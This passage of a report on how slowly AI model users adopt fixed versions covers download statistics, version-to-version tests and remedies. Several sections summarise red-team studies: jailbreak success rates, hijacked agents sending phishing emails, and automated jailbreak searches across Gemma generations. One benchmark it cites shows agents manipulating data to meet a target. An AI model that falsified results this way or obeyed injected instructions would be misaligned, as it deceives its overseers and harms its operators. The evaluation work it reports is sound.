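Without labels, a user can still detect changes by recording the commit hash of their copy and comparing it with the latest one on Hugging Face. If the hashes differ, something in the repository has changed, but it could be a safety fix or a corrected spelling mistake in the description. Unless the publisher has explained the change, the user has to check which files differ and then test the model.

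### Delays between GitHub and Hugging Face

News of a fix may also appear on a site the user doesn't follow. Many developers keep their training code on GitHub and publish the finished weights on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the two sites for 904 models in 325 families. On average, changes on GitHub showed up on Hugging Face 15.82 days later.

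This delay corresponds to publication in the painkiller example, but it doesn't measure how long corrected weights take to appear. The researchers compared when activity took place on each site and did not follow individual fixes from one to the other. Much of the activity also concerned code and documentation, and an edited training script doesn't produce a new model until somebody runs it.

The average may also leave out the worst cases, because a change that a developer never copies to Hugging Face has no delay to measure. The researchers say that some improvements are never copied and that the real gap is probably larger than the one they measured.

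In one case, the developer of an Indonesian version of BERT created its Hugging Face repository on 23 June 2020 and did not update it until 22 September. During those three months, the GitHub project received corrections to model names, a new training script and other changes. The developer then transferred only some of these changes to the Hugging Face copy.

The most common pattern, in 39.4% of families, was a brief overlap followed by a long period in which only one site stayed active. Meta's Llama is one example. Someone following such a project on GitHub could easily conclude that its developers had stopped working on it, even though new files were still appearing on Hugging Face.

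### How derivatives multiply the copies that need a fix

A fault in a popular model can also exist in the many models derived from it. Ajibode and colleagues traced the 52,227 models in their study to 299 "base models", an average of 175 models per base.

A developer can't use that average to work out how many copies need a particular fix. The researchers identified most base models from a field in each model's configuration file that describes its general design. Different generations can have the same label in this field, as with the family labels in Ollama's model lists, so two models may count as related even though neither contains any of the other's weights.

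Tracing which model another was derived from is harder. The researchers started with 196,211 language models and excluded 143,184 (73%), mainly because they could not identify a base model. Only 17% of the remaining models had names that indicated how the publisher had modified the original. A developer who wanted to warn everyone with an affected derivative would have trouble identifying them all.

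An invented family shows how the numbers grow. Suppose ten people train a model further for their own purposes, and volunteers then make quantised copies of the original and of each of the ten new models, in four sizes. There are now 55 sets of weights:

- The original developer can correct 1.
- Volunteers have to convert the corrected original again to replace 4.
- The ten people who trained the model further have to repeat their work to replace 10.
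- The remaining 40 need both steps, first the training and then the conversion.

If half of the people at each step apply the fix, the family will have 18 corrected sets of weights: the original, two of the four direct conversions, five of the ten retrained models and ten of the last 40. The other 37 will still have the fault. In general, if a share *p* of people apply the fix at each of *n* steps, it reaches *p*ⁿ of the copies at the end of the chain, or one in eight when *p* is one half and there are three steps.

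Some of the 37 might not matter. Further training may have removed the fault, or the derivative may do a job in which the fault never comes up. For example, a model retrained to sort emails into folders won't recommend a dose of painkillers.

Many derivatives may also have no regular users. Banyongrakkul and colleagues counted about 1.8 million models on Hugging Face in June 2025, but found only 3,018 of them in the 4,067 projects they had confirmed as using models. The rest may still have users, since people who chat with a model on their own laptop leave no trace in public code. Download counts give some indication of interest in these models. Even so, a developer with limited time could reach a good part of the software on GitHub by contacting the publishers of a few thousand models.

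### From public code to private systems

Companies that run models privately rarely publish their code, and Banyongrakkul's team warns that its findings may not apply to them. It isn't clear whether private systems lag more or less than the projects studied. The study included only projects that had published a release since the start of 2025, so it left out abandoned software that people may still be running. Private systems that nobody maintains could be much further behind, but a company whose income depends on a model may have staff whose job is to test new ones.

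The pattern of accumulation seems the least likely to carry over to private systems. Many open-source projects have a reason to keep old models because they offer a choice to users with different needs. A company that uses one model to sort invoices has little reason to run two for long, and will probably replace the old model when it wants a better one. Migrations could therefore make up a much larger share of model changes in private systems than the 3.1% in public code.

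Companies should have just as much trouble with names and version numbers, because they download models from the same repositories. A large company may keep better records of what it has installed, but those records won't help it tell whether a model called `ScandiBERT` has a successor.

A private system built on an open-source project has another delay that the public code doesn't show. If the project's developers replace their model in May and a company installs that release in October, the company runs the old model for five months longer than the project's history suggests.

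## Download records, usage logs and surveys

Public code can show that a developer chose a model, but not how often anyone loads it. Hugging Face's download records show this, and they include private companies whose machines contact the site. However, a "download" in these records doesn't always involve a new copy of the model.

### What Hugging Face counts

Hugging Face measures downloads of most models by counting requests for one small settings file, usually `config.json`. A model's repository can contain dozens of files, so counting every file would make one download look like dozens. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the count includes both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which only retrieve information about it.

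Hugging Face's download counts include HEAD requests, so its library's automatic check for updates can register as a download. Someone who restarts a program every morning could add 30 downloads in a month without transferring any weights.

Hugging Face counts GGUF files differently. Each file works on its own, so each counts as a download. Someone who downloads a repository with eight quantised copies of one model adds eight to the count.

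*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) removed many of these repeats by counting no more than one download per user per day in Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. It also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This reduced the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000, which accounted for 97.6% of downloads.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, covered a narrower group of about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. They removed unexplained spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the daily totals they collected themselves after that. A thread on Hugging Face's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, gives examples of all-time counts that fell, which would make the downloads for that day negative.

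Published totals can therefore differ widely. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months. Hugging Face measured about 2 billion for Alibaba's Qwen models in seven months, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. Alibaba may have included downloads from other sites.

### Old models at the top of the ranking

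On 14 August 2026, Hugging Face published an analysis of the year's activity. None of the 25 most downloaded models had come out in 2026, and 13 dated from 2022, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). theCUBE Research also reports that no 2026 model made the list, and adds that the ranking counts only downloads made during 2026, so downloads from earlier years don't explain the old models' lead. New models were still at a disadvantage, since one published in June had only about two months to collect downloads.

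The gap was far too large for timing alone to explain. One older model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 7.3 million a day. Qwen3.5-4B, which came out in February 2026 and had a strong launch by Lambert and Brand's measure, took 60 days to reach 6.3 million downloads.

Like nomic-embed-text, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is a small model for searching text by meaning, and replacing it would mean processing the whole text collection again. Repeated requests greatly inflate its download count, but many businesses have probably built it into working products, as theCUBE Research infers from the count. After Longpre and colleagues removed repeats, all 851,000 models in their study had only 2.2 billion downloads in total over five years. Hugging Face has grown since then, but one small model is unlikely to have gained 1.55 billion separate users in seven months.

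Researchers reported in 2024 that about half of the 1,000 most downloaded models changed between snapshots of the site. This is compatible with a top 25 full of old models, because the first 25 places could stay the same while 500 of the other 975 changed. Longpre and colleagues' data also point to a lot of movement below the very top. Their lists of the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks included 2,875 different models. After the first week, an average of about ten models a week appeared for the first time.

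A model can also drop out of the top 1,000 without losing users. Total downloads of the models Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, so a model with steady downloads would have slipped down the ranking. A model that enters the list may also be an old one. Turnover measures changes in relative popularity, and people may still be running the models that dropped out.

### A filter that removes the evidence

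Longpre and colleagues found that models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of downloads, which they attribute to outdated automatic software. They give the example of automated tests run by the developers of vLLM, which download OPT-125M, a small model Meta released in 2022. The tests use it because they have to load some model, and hardly anyone needs its answers.

To reduce this distortion, the researchers used a "rolling window" in many of their charts, counting a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This suits their main question of how influence has shifted among developers and countries, but those charts can't be used to measure how long people keep old models. If a hospital installed a 2023 model on a second server in 2025, the filter would remove that download along with those from vLLM's tests.

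Longpre and colleagues justify the one-year limit by saying that better or more efficient models usually appear well within that time. They may be right, but people don't necessarily switch when a better model appears. Their public dashboard can also show the data without the filter, but the data then include automated requests again.

### Qwen2.5 after the release of Qwen3

Comparing a model with its direct successor gives a better idea of whether people switch to the newer version. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and Qwen3 in April 2025. Lambert and Brand list lifetime downloads for both as of 23 May 2026, when Qwen2.5 had been out for about 20 months and Qwen3 for about 13. The monthly averages below are the totals divided by those periods. All the Qwen2.5 models are the "Instruct" versions, which Alibaba trained to follow instructions.

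| Qwen2.5 model | Downloads | Average per month | Closest Qwen3 model | Downloads | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 42.9 million | 2.1 million | 0.6B | 108 million | 8.3 million |
| 1.5B | 175 million | 8.8 million | 1.7B | 39.4 million | 3.0 million |
| 3B | 89.4 million | 4.5 million | 4B | 46.3 million | 3.6 million |
| 7B | 133.8 million | 6.7 million | 8B | 63 million | 4.8 million |
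| 14B | 37.6 million | 1.9 million | 14B | 17.1 million | 1.3 million |
| 32B | 22.2 million | 1.1 million | 32B | 34.1 million | 2.6 million |

The older model has more downloads than Qwen3 in four of the six sizes. It also has the higher monthly average, so its longer time on the site doesn't explain the lead. Growth in downloads across the site should have favoured Qwen3, because the older model's average includes earlier months when the site had fewer downloads.

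These totals aren't broken down by date, but Lambert and Brand's figures for the whole family make it very unlikely that Qwen2.5 received nearly all of its downloads before Qwen3 came out. At the end of August 2025, four months after Qwen3's release, all Qwen models together had 325.4 million downloads. By May 2026, the six Qwen2.5 models in the table alone had about 501 million. At least 175 million of those downloads would therefore have come after August, and probably many more, since the August total also included Qwen3 and other models.

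The 175 million figure could be somewhat too high, because the family total excludes the early spikes that Lambert and Brand removed, while the counts for individual models may include them. Still, downloads of Qwen2.5 clearly continued after its successor appeared. Only monthly figures for each model would show whether they fell and by how much.

Downloads can decline even without such a clear replacement. DeepSeek-OCR, a small model that reads text from images, was downloaded about 43,000 times a day in its first week, about 190,000 times a day in its third and fourth weeks, and about 96,000 times a day between its third and sixth months. An analyst who saw a fall of this size after a new release might wrongly attribute all of it to the release.

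Lambert and Brand compare models of the same age by dividing a model's downloads after a given number of days by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at that age. MiniMax M2.1, a large Chinese model, scored 4.16 after a week and 0.78 after 90 days. It was gaining downloads more slowly than its competitors had, but the score doesn't measure whether its early users had left.

### Llama's downloads and its use on OpenRouter

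Downloads and use can diverge widely, as they have for Meta's Llama models. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. According to Lambert and Brand, total Llama downloads rose from 323.7 million at the end of August 2025 to 476.0 million six months later, an increase of about 25 million a month.

Most of these were probably downloads of older models. In May 2026, no Llama 4 model was among the ten most downloaded in any size class, while the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 ranked first in its class with 152.4 million downloads. Its users had little reason to treat Llama 4 as an update, because even the smallest Llama 4 model is far too large for most of their machines.

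The results are very different on OpenRouter, where customers use hosted models. Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of open-model tokens there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter gave them figures only for each month's ten most used open models, so "zero" means that no Llama model was in the top ten, and some customers may still have been using one.

The two measures cover different groups. OpenRouter's customers rent models and can choose large ones, while many people who download Llama want something small enough to run on their own machines. Automated tests also add to Llama's download count but would not normally appear in OpenRouter's usage data.

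Downloads aren't a reliable guide to a single model's users, though they may reflect the broad shift from American to Chinese models. Lambert and Brand argue that all available usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends, but DeepSeek is another exception in their own data. Its models handled up to 75.6% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025, yet the company didn't overtake the French developer Mistral in total downloads until January 2026.

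Developers were also still building on Llama in February 2026, when it accounted for 11% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, down from a peak of 44% in August 2024. Meta had released few models in the preceding year, so many of the 2026 derivatives probably started from weights published in 2024. Despite their recent publication dates, they may still have any faults in those weights.

### How quickly OpenRouter's customers switch

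*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the fullest account of OpenRouter's traffic. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers couldn't read the conversations, but they had records of when each request took place, which model the customer chose and how many tokens it used.

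Early in that period, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together handled more than half of all open-model tokens. By late 2025 no single open model had more than 25%, and several newer ones had gained a substantial share within weeks of release. Lambert and Brand found an even faster rise for MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December 2025 and which had 27.2% of the tokens among the leading open models by January.

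Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that customers can switch easily and are eager to experiment. An OpenRouter customer can change models by editing one name in a request, which is much less work than replacing a self-hosted model. These figures cover open-weight models, but only their hosted use.

When total usage is growing, a model's falling share also exaggerates how quickly customers leave it. Suppose an old model handles 50 billion of a service's 100 billion weekly tokens. If new customers bring the total to 300 billion and use only newer models, the old model's share falls from 50% to 17% although nobody has stopped using it. Heavy users also make token share a poor measure of customer numbers, because one company running programming assistants all day can use more tokens than thousands of people chatting.

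Retention data come closer to measuring update lag, because they show how many customers in a group still use the same model months later. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some early users stay with a model far longer than people who start later. They call this the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect, because the model fits what those customers need and they keep it. A service can therefore have rapid turnover overall while a core of customers stays on an old version. Some of those customers may also have started using a newer model without giving up the old one.

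Customers can use a version of a closed model only until the provider retires it. The study's overall comparison of open and closed models doesn't show how many use it that long, because it groups all closed models together. A customer who moved from one version of Claude to the next wouldn't change closed models' share.

Researchers disagree about how typical OpenRouter is. Aubakirova and colleagues consider its traffic representative because it is large and global. Longpre and colleagues decided against using it, partly because its customers tend to choose models that have no API elsewhere. This objection seems strongest for closed models, because a company that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic or through a cloud reseller. A company that has tied its product to one model may switch much more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

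### Downloads without users and users without downloads

Download counts overstate the use of some models because they include automated requests, and they miss copies that run for years without contacting Hugging Face. The table gives four invented examples, each covering a 30-day month.

| What happens | Raw downloads | At most one per user per day | People using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test system loads an old model 50 times a day | 1,500 | 30 | 0 |
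| A small firm restarts its program every morning, and the program checks for updates | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| A hospital server runs all month on files from last year | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| A hosting company serves an old model from its own saved copy | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Removing repeats considerably reduces the first error but doesn't affect the second. The errors don't cancel out, because the number of tests that load a model is unrelated to the number of private servers that run it.

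The copies missing from download records are also the ones most likely to be out of date. A program that contacts Hugging Face each time it starts appears in the records and, with the default settings, receives any correction published under the same model name. A program in offline mode does neither. Download records therefore give most weight to machines that a fix can reach and almost none to machines that no longer check for updates.

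Many users are also missing from the original model's count because they downloaded it from somebody else. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen had published 54. In Longpre and colleagues' data for models less than a year old in August 2025, the publisher with the most downloads, at 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models in formats that run on personal computers. People who pull a model from Ollama's library don't add to the original's count on Hugging Face either.

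Downloads of the original could therefore fall because people switched to a successor, or because they downloaded a smaller copy of the same old model instead. Adding the copies' downloads to the original's, as Longpre and colleagues do in some of their analyses, would give a better estimate of how many people downloaded the model in some form, but it would not show how many had stopped using it.

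Counts of software downloads have the same weakness. They can show how many times machines fetched a new release, but a machine still running the old one may download nothing and so not appear in the count. After a security release of Keras, a library for building AI models, researchers counted downloads and described their evidence as suggestive rather than proof.

### What operators could report

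Download records and usage logs don't show why someone keeps an old version. A server might still run a model from 2024 because its owner tested the successor and rejected it, or because the owner forgot that the server existed. These studies all used machine records, and none asked operators how old their versions were or how they decide when to update.

Researchers could survey operators, but a question like "Do you keep your AI systems up to date?" encourages people to overstate how current their systems are, and many would not know which version they have. It would be better to have operators run a command that displays the version of their serving software and the digest of each model, and paste in the result. Researchers could then ask when they last changed each one and why.

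Researchers could also contact the same operators 30 and 90 days after a known release to measure lag without relying on memory. They would still struggle to reach the slowest group, because no one would respond about a forgotten server. A large organisation could partly solve this by first searching its own network for AI servers, then asking who is responsible for each one and including those with no owner in the results.

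## Tests of older versions against newer ones

Researchers can give an old and a new version of a model the same tasks to find out how much, if anything, an operator misses by keeping the old one. Scans, code histories and download counts can't show this because they record a version's age, not its behaviour. In the open-weight families researchers have compared this way, newer versions were usually more capable but not reliably harder to misuse.

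### Three DeepSeek releases

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published tests of four American models and three from DeepSeek: R1 from January 2025, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1 from August. CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of calling the developers' APIs, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The DeepSeek results therefore describe what a self-hosting user gets, without a provider's filters.

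With a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training), R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tried to hijack agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, by feeding them malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528 followed these instructions 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

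CAISI rated R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original R1 must have answered between 94% and 100% of the same requests. The May update therefore improved resistance to that jailbreak by at most six percentage points. Users who moved from R1-0528 to V3.1, the newest and most capable of the three, lost a little safety.

NIST's announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying "American AI dominates", a reason for some caution about the comparison between countries. But CAISI had no obvious stake in how DeepSeek's versions ranked against each other.

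The AI safety organisation FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak already posted on social media for DeepSeek V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, V4-Pro.

### Four generations of Gemma

Google's Gemma models show a clearer step backwards. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, started with 400 harmful requests from a standard collection. A program disguised them, for example as role play or encoded text, then kept the most successful versions and altered those again, for 200 rounds. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. Mitra ran the search three times against each generation.

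| Model | Weights | Harmful answers to the original requests | Harmful answers after the search | Cybercrime only | Misinformation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 5.2% | 21.3% | 70.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 5.2% | 19.0% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 11.3% | 33.7% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 4.6% | 12.3% | 1.9% | 52.8% |

The last two columns also show results after the search. Someone who moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 got a model that was easier to misuse. Gemma 4 did best overall, but it produced misinformation far more often than Gemma 2.

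Three runs per model are too few for statistical significance, and Mitra presents the pattern as only directional. It held in every run, with Gemma 3's best result worse than the worst result of Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. The judging is less reliable. When a larger model reviewed 46 answers that the first judge had labeled harmful, it also labeled 34 of them harmful. The models differ in size as well as generation.

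Mitra then replayed the attacks developed against each generation on the other three, and they produced harmful answers only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Even updating to a weaker model can therefore disable known attacks, at least until somebody searches for new ones. The DeepSeek jailbreak suggests that this protection is unreliable.

### Hijacking, rule-breaking and insecure code

Resistance to hijacking matters to nearly every operator of an agent, since the operator is usually the victim. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that these attacks have become slightly less successful over time, but that attackers who got ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. The figures come from the developers themselves.

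CAISI found better results for one open-weight model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. It judged the model probably more robust than other open-weight models. This comparison with competitors does not show how much of GLM-5.2's resistance was new in version 5.2.

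Agents can also break rules without any attacker. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), later extended to 2026 models, puts agents under pressure to meet a target. In one scenario, an assistant preparing a journal submission has to check whether the data pass a statistical threshold. Models often manipulated the data until they passed. The benchmark has 40 scenarios, each in two wordings, and a panel of four AI judges scores the harm from 0 to 5.

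The researchers compared nine models with predecessors from 2025. The share of runs with serious rule-breaking fell in five pairs and rose in four, but most of the changes were small enough to be chance. The open-weight Kimi K2 rose from 32.5% to 33.8%, a difference of one run out of 80. GLM's rate fell from 30.4% to 25.0%, which could also be chance, but its average harm score fell from 1.96 to 0.92, more than chance would explain. The two clear increases were in closed models. OpenAI's GPT rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5, and xAI's Grok rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20.

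Small updates can also undo progress. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that resistance to attacks improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but that Fable 5.1 then lost most of the gain.

The evidence for updating is stronger for models that write software. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models from seven families write 380,800 programs, then ran each program to check whether it worked and whether it withstood an attack. In all seven families, five of which were open-weight, the newest model wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest. A team that still generates code with an early release is probably adding flaws that a newer one would avoid.

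Even here, some regressions don't show in the averages. The newest closed models again made certain memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided, and most models, old and new, still wrote code that lets attackers forge log entries. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to repeat their security checks whenever they change models.

### Right answers that become wrong

A newer model can score higher overall and still fail at questions the old one answered correctly. Researchers call such a change a negative flip. The change in the number of right answers is a subtraction:

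change = answers that went from wrong to right − answers that went from right to wrong

A benchmark score is a total, so a newer version that gets 20 more questions right could have improved on 20 and worsened on none, or improved on 400 and worsened on 380.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted the losses in five updates within open-weight families. The table shows their results for the update from Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) to Qwen3 (8 billion).

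| Test | Gain in accuracy, percentage points | Questions the old model got right | Of those, wrong under the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| GPQA (multiple choice, hard science) | 4.5 | 147 | 61 (41.5%) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 7.5 | 3,437 | 180 (5.2%) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.2 | 125 | 15 (12.0%) |
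| MBPP (programming) | 2.8 | 296 | 40 (13.5%) |

On the 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, about 430 answers changed from wrong to right and 365 changed from right to wrong. More than a quarter of the results therefore changed, but the net gain was only about 63 correct answers.

That overstates the damage, because the models had to pick an option without reasoning first and got fewer than half the questions right. Some of the old model's correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, and flips on this test were most common where the old model was least confident. The school mathematics result, where only 2.6% of right answers were lost, is probably a better guide to tasks a model does well.

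Sometimes a newer version also gets a lower overall score on a benchmark. Llama 3.1 scored 0.6 points lower than Llama 3 on MMLU-Pro but 23.6 points higher on MATH, so whether the update was an improvement depends on what the user needs.

The earlier study *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found more negative flips in updates with smaller overall gains. Sheng and Lu's MMLU-Pro results roughly fit that pattern, but in their GPQA results, the update with the largest gain, from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, also lost the largest share of right answers. The size of an update's average gain therefore does not reliably indicate how many right answers it will lose.

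An invented example shows how a better average can break a working application. A company uses a model to send 1,000 customer emails a day to the right department:

- The old model gets 900 right. Staff have learned which kinds of email confuse it and check those by hand, which catches 90 of the 100 mistakes. Ten emails go astray.
- The new model gets 920 right. It corrects 60 of the old mistakes but makes 40 new ones among emails that nobody checks. Of the 40 old mistakes that remain, staff catch 36. Now 44 emails go astray.

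The model's accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, but the number of lost emails has more than quadrupled. The company could redesign its checks and end up better off than before, but it would first have to find out where the new mistakes are.

Running both versions side by side is hard to do well. Sheng and Lu sent the old model the 10% of questions that looked most likely to have flipped from right to wrong. In the three trials they report, accuracy clearly improved in only one, by 1.8 points. In the other two, the correct new answers they gave up cancelled out or outweighed the correct old answers they recovered.

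### The prime-number test of 2023

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published the best-known study of changes between versions, which compared the March and June versions of two hosted models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found both improvements and declines, but most of the attention went to GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers, which had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

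The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version still called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. On a list of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, though neither works out whether a number is prime. Both would score 50% on a list that is half primes.

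Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the test didn't show a loss of capability. Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with a mixture of prime and composite numbers and reported that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-4 does seem to have got worse at that task with their prompt, but by much less than the first figures suggested.

The distinction matters less to developers whose software depends on the model. A program built around the March version's answers would have behaved differently in June whether or not GPT-4 had become less able. Some users of hosted models had a similar experience in April 2025, before OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o.

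### Why researchers need fixed versions

Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 half of that study, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes this as part of a "versioning problem". A result about a model is informative only if the same name still refers to the same system, and other scientists can check the result only while that system is available. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed provider that lets users choose an exact version, commits to keeping it available and offers assurance that both promises hold.

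Researchers who download weights can keep a known version for as long as they need it. For them, a long update lag is deliberate and useful. It also lets them compare generations of a model. Mitra could test Gemma 1 in 2026 because Google's 2024 weights were still available to run.

Publishers can change or remove model files, so Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording where and when a model was downloaded and, if possible, storing a copy. Even with the same copy, results can vary with the serving software, the hardware and the precision of the weights, so researchers should report those as well.

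### When waiting is reasonable

These comparisons support different rules for the two kinds of lag. After a security fix to serving software, nearly all the emails in the example would still go to the same places. Waiting to install the fix leaves any machine that strangers can reach exposed to attack, and has almost no benefit beyond allowing time for a short test. There is more reason to wait when a release bundles the fix with other changes, as Ollama's do, or when a researcher wants to keep the software constant during an experiment, but these exceptions are narrow. The researcher can put the machine behind a firewall until the experiment ends.

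Whether an operator should switch to new weights depends on how it uses the model and which failures it most wants to avoid. A software team has good evidence that newer models write safer code, so it has a reason to update. The email company has a reason to wait until it has found the new mistakes that the update introduces. An operator of Gemma 2 whose main worry was harmful answers would have done better to skip Gemma 3.

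A correction for one dangerous fault, such as the invented painkiller error, falls between these cases. It arrives as new weights, so it can turn other right answers wrong. But counting how many answers changed isn't enough to decide whether to install it, because one fatal dose is far worse than forty misdirected emails. An operator can switch off the affected function while testing the new version, which removes most of the danger without rushing the decision.

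### Who benefits from better safeguards

These safety scores all describe models with their built-in safeguards in place. Because self-hosting users can remove those safeguards, CAISI notes that the models are at least as easy to misuse as its prompt-only tests suggest. Developers have tried to make weights resist harmful retraining, but Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 training examples can undo that protection.

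The safeguards behind Gemma 4's better scores therefore do little to stop someone who wants harmful answers and has the skill to retrain the model. Retraining is sometimes unnecessary. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tests that asked it to develop working attacks on software.

The scores measure the benefit to operators who leave the safeguards on, even if their users try to get round them. A school that runs a chatbot for its pupils will leave the safeguards on, and the pupils can type prompts but can't alter the weights. That school would therefore benefit from moving from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4.

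Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may produce safeguards that are harder to remove. Casper and colleagues report that this has worked best when developers filtered out whole areas of science, and less well for simple behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. A newer model trained this way could be safer even when someone tries to misuse it, but anyone who wanted the missing knowledge could keep using an older model that had it.

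## Ways to shorten the lag, and what is known about each

The user in the painkiller example waited 54 days for the corrected weights. Hearing about the fix and deciding whether to install it took 42 of those days, while a faster download would have saved two days at most. The table lists the main remedies and which parts of the lag each could shorten.

| Remedy | Part of the lag it could shorten | Who has to act |
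|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | Notice, decision and installation | The maker of the software |
| Security labels, CVEs and inventories | Notice | The maker, then the operator |
| Licence clauses | Decision | The developer, then every user |
| Removal from a hosting site | Notice, but only for people who download again | The publisher or the site |
| Legal duties on manufacturers | Publication and notice | The manufacturer |
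| Safeguards before release | None, but they can reduce the number of fixes needed | The developer |

There seem to be no published measurements of how many days any of these remedies saves for AI models. Most of the evidence is about how each one works and where it has failed.

### Automatic updates in Chrome

Google's browser, Chrome, can run a small model called Gemini Nano on the user's own computer. The weights are closed, and Google updates them much as it would update a hosted model. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) describes the steps:

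1. The first time a website calls one of Chrome's AI functions, such as summarising a text, Chrome tests the computer's graphics hardware. It then downloads a version that suits the machine, for example one with 2 billion or 4 billion weights.
2. Chrome checks for a newer version each time the browser starts.
3. It downloads the new version in the background while the old one keeps working.
4. When the download is complete, Chrome switches to the new weights without a restart.

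Chrome users don't have to hear about the update, decide anything, or wait for someone to convert the model. Some of Chrome's functions, such as proofreading, need an adapter, and every new base model needs new adapters, but Google supplies both the model and the adapters. Chrome can also delete a model that has gone unused for 30 days, so a forgotten copy is less likely to stay around for years.

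Some lag remains, because a browser may stay open for three weeks without checking for a new model. Google's guide gives no figures for how quickly updates reach people.

Every update is a complete new download. The models take up about 4 gigabytes, and Chrome requires about 20 gigabytes of free space before it first installs them, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026). Some users were annoyed to find such a large file they hadn't asked for. Google confirmed in a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* that it had been downloading models this way since 2024. Users can turn the feature off.

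Another drawback is that a website can't check which version of the model Chrome is using, so if the site's summaries suddenly get worse, its developer can't easily tell whether a new model is the reason. An organisation that needs to test each version before using it would find this arrangement hard to accept.

Microsoft also distributes AI components through Windows Update, including the software that runs models on different manufacturers' chips. It publishes a dated list of versions, and users can check their update history to see which ones they have. They can use the list to work out one machine's lag to the day.

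### When the updater is the weak point

An updater can install programs without asking the user, so a flaw in it can be worse than the flaws it is meant to fix. In January 2026 the security company Striga reported two flaws in the updater of Ollama for Windows, CVE-2026-42248 and CVE-2026-42249. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer security team, published a warning about them on 29 April. The updater did not check that a download came from Ollama, and an attacker who could tamper with the download could put a program on the machine without the user noticing.

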